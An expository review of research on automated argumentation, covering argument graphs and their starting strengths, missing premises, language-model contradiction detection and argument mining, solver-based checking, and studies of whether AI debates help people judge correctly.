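No published study seems to have had people take part in these exchanges. The closest is the Persona experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which participants rated arguments on a five-point scale from 0.1 to 0.9. People can evidently supply such numbers, but Persona doesn't use them as starting strengths in a graph. Vasileiou and colleagues, including Rago and Toni, point out in a 2026 paper that current benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments, rather than conversations with several turns.

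Real people may also be hard to persuade. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three comments on a topic such as universal basic income. Their overall distribution of views changed little, though on average they moved slightly towards more balanced positions.

Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, use survey data from 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians and merge the two sides' graphs instead of simulating an exchange. The disputed arguments are 64 possible peace agreements, and an agreement counts as common ground if its strength in the merged graph is above 0.5. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.448 with one based on the respondents' own choices.

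The merged graph ranked 63 agreements above the status quo, and 55 of these were among the 56 that a majority of respondents preferred to it. Cavatorta and Rago admit that this is easy to achieve. A program that ranked all 64 agreements above the status quo would have done slightly better. The survey didn't record respondents' reasons, so this experiment tested how to combine preferences, not arguments.

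Merging can also hide a conflict that an exchange would reveal. In an illustration with two hypothetical citizens, the common ground includes an agreement under which Palestinians recognise Israel and settlement building continues. The Palestinian citizen ranks this agreement last, but the Israeli citizen's stronger support outweighs that opposition. In an exchange, the two citizens' stances would still differ, so the conflict would count as unresolved.

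### Where the strengths come from

Rago and colleagues suggest that a machine could get its starting strengths from votes in reviews, and a person could get theirs from their own views. They assume suitable graphs of both agents exist and don't try to construct them.

Later work gets argument strengths from several sources. Cavatorta and Rago also took reasons from opinion polls and gave a reason with 69% agreement a strength of 0.69. But this measures how many people accept a reason, not how much it should count. In *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026), users only rank the arguments, and the method computes strengths from the ranking. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), the agent that writes an argument also sets its strength, with the caveat that the results are "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". Language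 models can supply strengths too.

The choice of starting strengths can decide the outcome. In the delivery example, the machine's conclusion changes if it gives the faulty gauge a strength of 0.63, but not 0.62. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies such graphs to online discussions, calls this choice "critical yet underexplored". In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) want people to be able to contest the strengths, which would help with conflicts like the one over the three delivery arguments. They also say it is unclear whether existing rules keep rankings stable when the numbers change slightly.

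The rule also matters. With DF-QuAD, a single attacker of strength 1 makes all other attackers irrelevant, because v⁻ is already 1. Cavatorta and Rago use QEM instead, because with DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument's supporters doesn't always strengthen the argument.

### Contradictions go unnoticed

An agent can hold a positive stance on "Ann has the car", "Bob has the car" and "they don't both have it" at the same time. If each argument starts with a strength of 0.9 and nobody has drawn an attack between them, each keeps that strength. The graphs can't contain cycles, so they can't include all the attacks between these arguments. For the same reason, the machine's argument A and the person's argument B can't attack each other, so the example above had to make the arrival a separate argument, with reasons for and against it.

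Rago and colleagues don't discuss consistency, and their arguments have no formulas for a program to check. A designer could attach formulas to the arguments and run a solver on the formulas of the arguments that an agent accepts. But somebody would have to write out the missing premises, a step these graphs were meant to make unnecessary.

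## Language models: finding counterarguments in ordinary text

All the systems described so far start from formulas, rules or arguments that somebody has already written out, but an ordinary dispute contains only sentences. For example, the machine tells the person that the parcel will arrive today because the road is open and the gauge reads full, and the person answers that the depot is on strike. Most people would recognise the answer as an objection at once, but a program can't apply the formal definitions until it has worked out what the sentences mean and what both sides left unsaid.

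### Missing premises

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or claim an *enthymeme*. Taken literally, the person's answer contains only s, and the machine's message contains p, q and r. All four can be true together, so a solver reports no conflict. The answer also isn't an argument against the arrival, because s alone doesn't entail ¬r.

Suppose the person adds that the parcel therefore won't come. A check that includes the claims now finds a contradiction, but the only minimal inconsistent set is {r, ¬r}. This set shows only that the person and the machine disagree about the parcel, which they already knew, and it leaves out the strike. If somebody adds the unspoken premise that a strike means no arrival today, s→¬r, then {r, s, s→¬r} is inconsistent too. To trace the conflict back to the road and the gauge, the program also needs the machine's unspoken rule, p∧q→r.

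Finding a premise that completes an argument is easy. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) recall the old objection that any argument becomes valid if one adds a conditional from its stated premises to its conclusion. Validity therefore can't show that the speaker meant the added premise, and whoever adds it risks attacking a straw man.

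If the person says only that the gauge is faulty, a program that wrongly assumes they are denying the arrival will add t→¬r, meaning that a faulty gauge implies no parcel today. A solver then reports a contradiction, and the program has turned an undercutting defeater into a rebuttal. It can then "refute" the person by pointing out that vans with faulty gauges often arrive, which the person never denied.

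To limit such inventions, Pastor and Oostdijk had annotators choose one of Walton's argument schemes, write it as a conditional, and add whatever else was needed for the conclusion to follow. The annotators worked on 1,482 tweets about Covid and immigration. Their agreement was 0.516, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Trained people with detailed guidelines agree only moderately, so we shouldn't expect a program to find one correct reconstruction for every argument.

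Missing premises are also often the most worth disputing. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims that a slogan only implied, but objected at once when pilot versions stated the same claims openly.

### Labelling pairs of statements

A language model can compare two statements without formulas by judging whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither, a task called *natural language inference*. The model can draw on what it has learned about strikes and parcels, so nobody has to write s→¬r. Contradiction is usually defined more loosely in this task than inconsistency is in logic, since the two statements only have to be "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously".

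*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested 13 models on statement pairs, each labelled by 100 people. On pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it chose the majority label 94.5% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol 92.4%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, chose it 59.2% of the time.

Among the less clear cases, "contradiction" was the most common label for 275 pairs. On average, 62% of the 100 people chose it for these pairs, and they were never unanimous. Gemma, the best model on the clear cases, labelled only 195 of the 275 as contradictions.

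Counterarguments are hard to find in ordinary text partly because many statements conflict only under an unstated assumption. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" sound contradictory if Cassie buys the coffee for herself, but not if she buys it for her colleagues. In classical logic, adding information to an inconsistent set of statements cannot make it consistent. So if an explanation removes the contradiction, the conflict was between the statements and an unstated assumption.

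Chan and colleagues asked the same 13 models to write such explanations. An explanation succeeded if Gemma judged that it didn't contradict the first statement and that, together with the first statement, it entailed the second. The best model, gpt-5.6-sol, succeeded in 62.6% of cases and the worst in 11.3%. Most models avoided a new contradiction more often than they made the second statement follow. Gemma's verdicts are uncertain, since it agreed with two of the researchers on only 82.3% of 79 explanations that they had judged alike.

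Before a program announces a counterargument, it could look for a way in which both statements might be true. Suppose a model labels "the depot is on strike" and "the parcel arrives today" as contradictory. Both might be true if the van left before the strike began, so the program could ask the person whether it did. The program shouldn't assume so, because an explanation can reconcile two statements without being true, and the person may still have a good objection.

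### Recognising an attack on an inference

The claim that a gauge is faulty doesn't contradict the claim that it reads full, since both can be true. A program therefore needs a separate label for attacks on an inference, such as the one drawn from the gauge's reading.

*Argument mining* means extracting arguments and the relations between them from text. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) use the example argument that the lawn is wet, so it rained. They call "the lawn isn't wet at all" a rebuttal, although ASPIC+ would count it as undermining because it denies a premise. Their example of an "undercut", that the sprinkler ran overnight, is an undercutting defeater in Pollock's sense.

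The system builds a graph in stages:

1. A language model picks out the statements that belong to the argument.
2. It identifies the main conclusion.
3. It looks for statements that support or attack this conclusion, then for statements that support or attack those, and so on.
4. It can add unstated premises.
5. For each attack, it looks at the inferences that involve the attacked statement and decides whether one of them is the real target. If so, the program redirects the attack to that inference.

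Pirozelli and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the system found the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases and got 80.6% of the compared links right. Two annotators gave its handling of undercutting defeaters an average of 2.90 out of 3, but only eight arguments contained any, and an argument that didn't need one automatically scored 3. If all the lost points came from those eight, their average was about 2.5.

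The system did much worse on standard datasets of medical abstracts and student essays, where Pirozelli and colleagues ran a simpler version without the undercut step. The F1 scores below are out of 100 and fall when a system misses items or reports wrong ones. The comparison system is from 2022.

| Texts | System | Finding statements | Labelling relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | language model, whole task | 59.7 | 19.3 |
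| Medical abstracts | 2022 system, whole task | 70.9 | 38.7 |
| Medical abstracts | language model, given the correct statements | – | 46.2 |
| Student essays | language model, whole task | 33.0 | 0.3 |
| Student essays | 2022 system, whole task | 85.2 | 55.2 |
| Student essays | language model, given the correct statements | – | 22.7 |

Much of the failure comes from strict scoring. A statement counts as found only if it begins and ends exactly where the annotators marked it, and every relation involving a statement with the wrong boundaries also counts as wrong. When the researchers accepted a 60% overlap, the score for finding statements in the essays rose to about 82.

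Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the problem isn't understanding the arguments. The results on the essays give reason to doubt this, because the model scored less than half as well as the 2022 system even when given the correct statements. The model did better than the 2022 system on the abstracts, but that system had to find the statements itself.

A program can also use wording to find inferences. Bhattacharjee and Anand (2025), in *AKReF*, point out that existing datasets label statements and the relations between them but not the inference rules, so an undercutting defeater has nothing to attack. AKReF finds rules through words such as "therefore", "because" and "hence", and represents each rule separately in the graph. In a version of Pollock's red-light example, the word "therefore" marks the defeasible rule that the red light attacks.

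Bhattacharjee and Anand demonstrate the method on a student essay and use the resulting graph to find sets of arguments that a reader could accept together. In the delivery dispute, the word "so" in the machine's message would reveal the rule that the faulty gauge attacks. If the machine had put the reading and the prediction in separate sentences, there would be no such word to find. AKReF can represent unstated premises and claims, but somebody still has to identify them.

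Another option is to have language models state their reasons in a structured form from the start. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a debate system called CHAL, in which each agent records its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims as numbered items and lists the items each claim depends on. The format draws on the ASPIC+ classification of attacks, and a challenger must choose from a fixed list of attack strategies. The defender then refutes, concedes or defers the challenge, and another language model decides who was right.

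This makes it much easier to tell what a challenge is aimed at than in free text, but it doesn't establish that the challenge succeeds. Giovannelli and Kent ran debates between o4-mini agents on whether free will exists, with one agent arguing as an empiricist and another as a believer in the supernatural. The empiricist did better when the judge scored only logic, but the believer did better when the judge scored only ethics, although the arguments were similar. The judge's instructions played much the same role as the explicit ranking that determines which attacks succeed in ASPIC+.

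CHAL also scores each position by multiplying the average strength of its n claims by n/(n+1). A position with one claim of strength 1 scores 0.5, while one with three claims of strength 0.7 scores 0.525. The formula favors positions with more claims, so even a decisive objection, such as a strike, would score below three middling ones if it were the only claim.

### Translating text for a solver

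In the systems above, a language model decides whether two statements conflict. The model can instead prepare the text for a solver, which then decides.

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, receives a premise, a claim and the relation between them, and writes the missing premises.
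2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what, and a second program turns that graph into a formula.
3. The program compares the smallest parts of the formulas. Parts with similar enough wording become the same letter. If a classifier judges that two parts conflict, one becomes the negation of the other.
4. A SAT solver checks whether the premises entail the claim or contradict it.

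For example, one premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. The model adds the statement that odour is a negative environmental impact.

Step 3 is necessary because people rarely use the same words for the same thing, but it introduces errors. In one of Feng and Hunter's examples, "walking" and "moving" are similar enough to become the same letter. The solver can then correctly infer that a walking tiger is moving, but it can also infer that a moving tiger is walking, when the tiger might be running. In another example, one sentence says that a tiger is walking in the cage and the other says that it is sleeping in the cage. The classifier correctly finds that walking and sleeping conflict, but it also finds a conflict between the parts about the cage, although both sentences put the tiger there.

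Feng and Hunter tested the system on 420 pairs of statements from a collection of short argumentative texts. A third of the pairs were entailments, a third contradictions and a third unrelated, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.333. With no added premises, the system's accuracy was 0.426. Adding one premise raised it to 0.512, and adding a chain of four raised it to 0.555. The share of contradictions it detected rose from 31% to 52%.

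These figures don't show how well the system would find counterarguments in a new conversation, because the language model was told which statements contradict each other and only had to write the missing premises that explain why. Unrelated pairs received no added premises. The test therefore measures how often the system can still detect a known relation after parsing, matching and running the solver. Even with this help, the system missed almost half of the contradictions.

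The dataset also distinguishes rebuttals from attacks on an inference, but Feng and Hunter label both as contradictions. A language model asked to explain how "the gauge is faulty" contradicts "the gauge reads full" may well add the false premise that a faulty gauge never reads full.

*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), a companion paper, examines whether added premises make a claim follow. In one example, Jane is a professor who teaches piano, and the claim is that she spent the morning drinking coffee and reading. The missing premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day. For each of two datasets, the table gives the percentage of 250 such arguments in which the solver found that the claim followed.

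| Missing premises | Short stories (ANLI) | Debate arguments (ARCT) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| the one supplied with the dataset | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| one from the language model | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| three from the language model | 71.6% | 56.0% |

In the first row, the solver found that half of the claims about the stories followed without the missing premise, which these arguments are supposed to need. Loose word matching is probably responsible. Adding the datasets' own premises made almost no difference, whereas adding the model's premises helped a lot. One likely reason is that the model had seen the claim and so used words that were easier to match with it. If so, the improvement partly reflects wording rather than better reasoning.

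Other systems avoid translation into logic by asking a language model for a graph of arguments with strengths. Freedman and colleagues introduced *argumentative LLMs* in 2025 to check whether claims are true. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a starting strength, and a fixed rule then computes the claim's final strength. *MArgE* (2025) extends this to several language models and describes the original test, which counts a claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) starts every claim at 0.5 and adds "uncertain" as a third verdict. This is sensible because a claim that starts at 0.5 and has equally strong arguments on both sides stays at 0.5, which the original test would count as true.

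As in the argumentative exchanges of Rago and colleagues, the starting strengths can decide the verdict, and here a language model chooses them.

### What the solver's answer is worth

Mirsky and colleagues' warning that formal guarantees depend on accurate and complete extraction applies to all of these systems. Small errors also accumulate across formulas. The conflict between the machine's argument and the person's strike involves five formulas. If a program gets each one right nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a study that found the same problem in practice, with language models doing well on the separate steps of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when they had to perform the steps in sequence.

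A solver's report of a contradiction deserves more trust than a report of consistency, however, because it can come with a minimal inconsistent set, whose few sentences a person can check. In the delivery dispute, the program could prompt the person to confirm that the depot is on strike and that a strike means no parcel today. If both sides confirm their sentences, the contradiction is certain, even if the language model that wrote them down is unreliable. If the person rejects one, the program has misrepresented the objection.

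When the program finds no contradiction, people have nothing comparable to check. The two sides may agree, or the program may have missed a premise or used different letters for "arrives" and "turns up". People leave so much unsaid that finding no contradiction in their words is weak evidence that they agree.

This favours using a solver to check objections that a language model generates. The model can identify the strike as relevant and supply s→¬r, and the solver can check that this produces a contradiction. Vasileiou and colleagues also propose linking each argument to the passage it came from, so that people can see which parts the model added.

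The faulty gauge example needs a different check because there is no contradiction to find. The program could ask the person whether they think the parcel won't come, or only that the gauge is no reason to expect it. The answer would probably distinguish a rebuttal from an undercutting defeater more reliably than any of the classifiers above.

### Do counterarguments improve people's judgment?

Finding counterarguments is more useful if hearing them helps people reach the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 non-experts on the topics. Each question had one true and one false answer. One was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research.

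Participants first chose an answer. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. For others, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, right or wrong. Some debate readers then discussed the debate in groups. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the debate or the single copy's argument, but before any group discussion.

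| What participants heard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| a debate, later discussed with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| a debate, later discussed with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The only statistically significant change is the increase in the first row. This result is encouraging but not conclusive. Participants who guessed would be right half the time. The first group started well below that, so its score would probably have risen somewhat even if people had guessed again. The two groups that started near 50% improved by 11 and 4 percentage points. The single adviser is also a weak baseline, since people who always believed an adviser that was wrong half the time would score about 50%.

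Accuracy barely changed among people who discussed the debate with one another afterwards, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Across the first two groups, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

The debaters wrote freely, and no solver checked whether their replies were counterarguments in any formal sense. The study therefore tests the effect of hearing both sides. It can't show whether people would learn more from a program that identified the exact premise or inference in dispute.

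Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this change was not statistically significant. These results matter for systems like CHAL, in which a language model decides whether an objection succeeds.

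In another test, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed each debate after the researchers gave some of them a true belief about the topic and others a false one. A copy with the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time when it was in the minority, while a copy with the false belief in the minority switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. When the panel had three different models instead, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%, respectively. This reversal could be due to chance in panels of three, but it was statistically significant in panels of seven.
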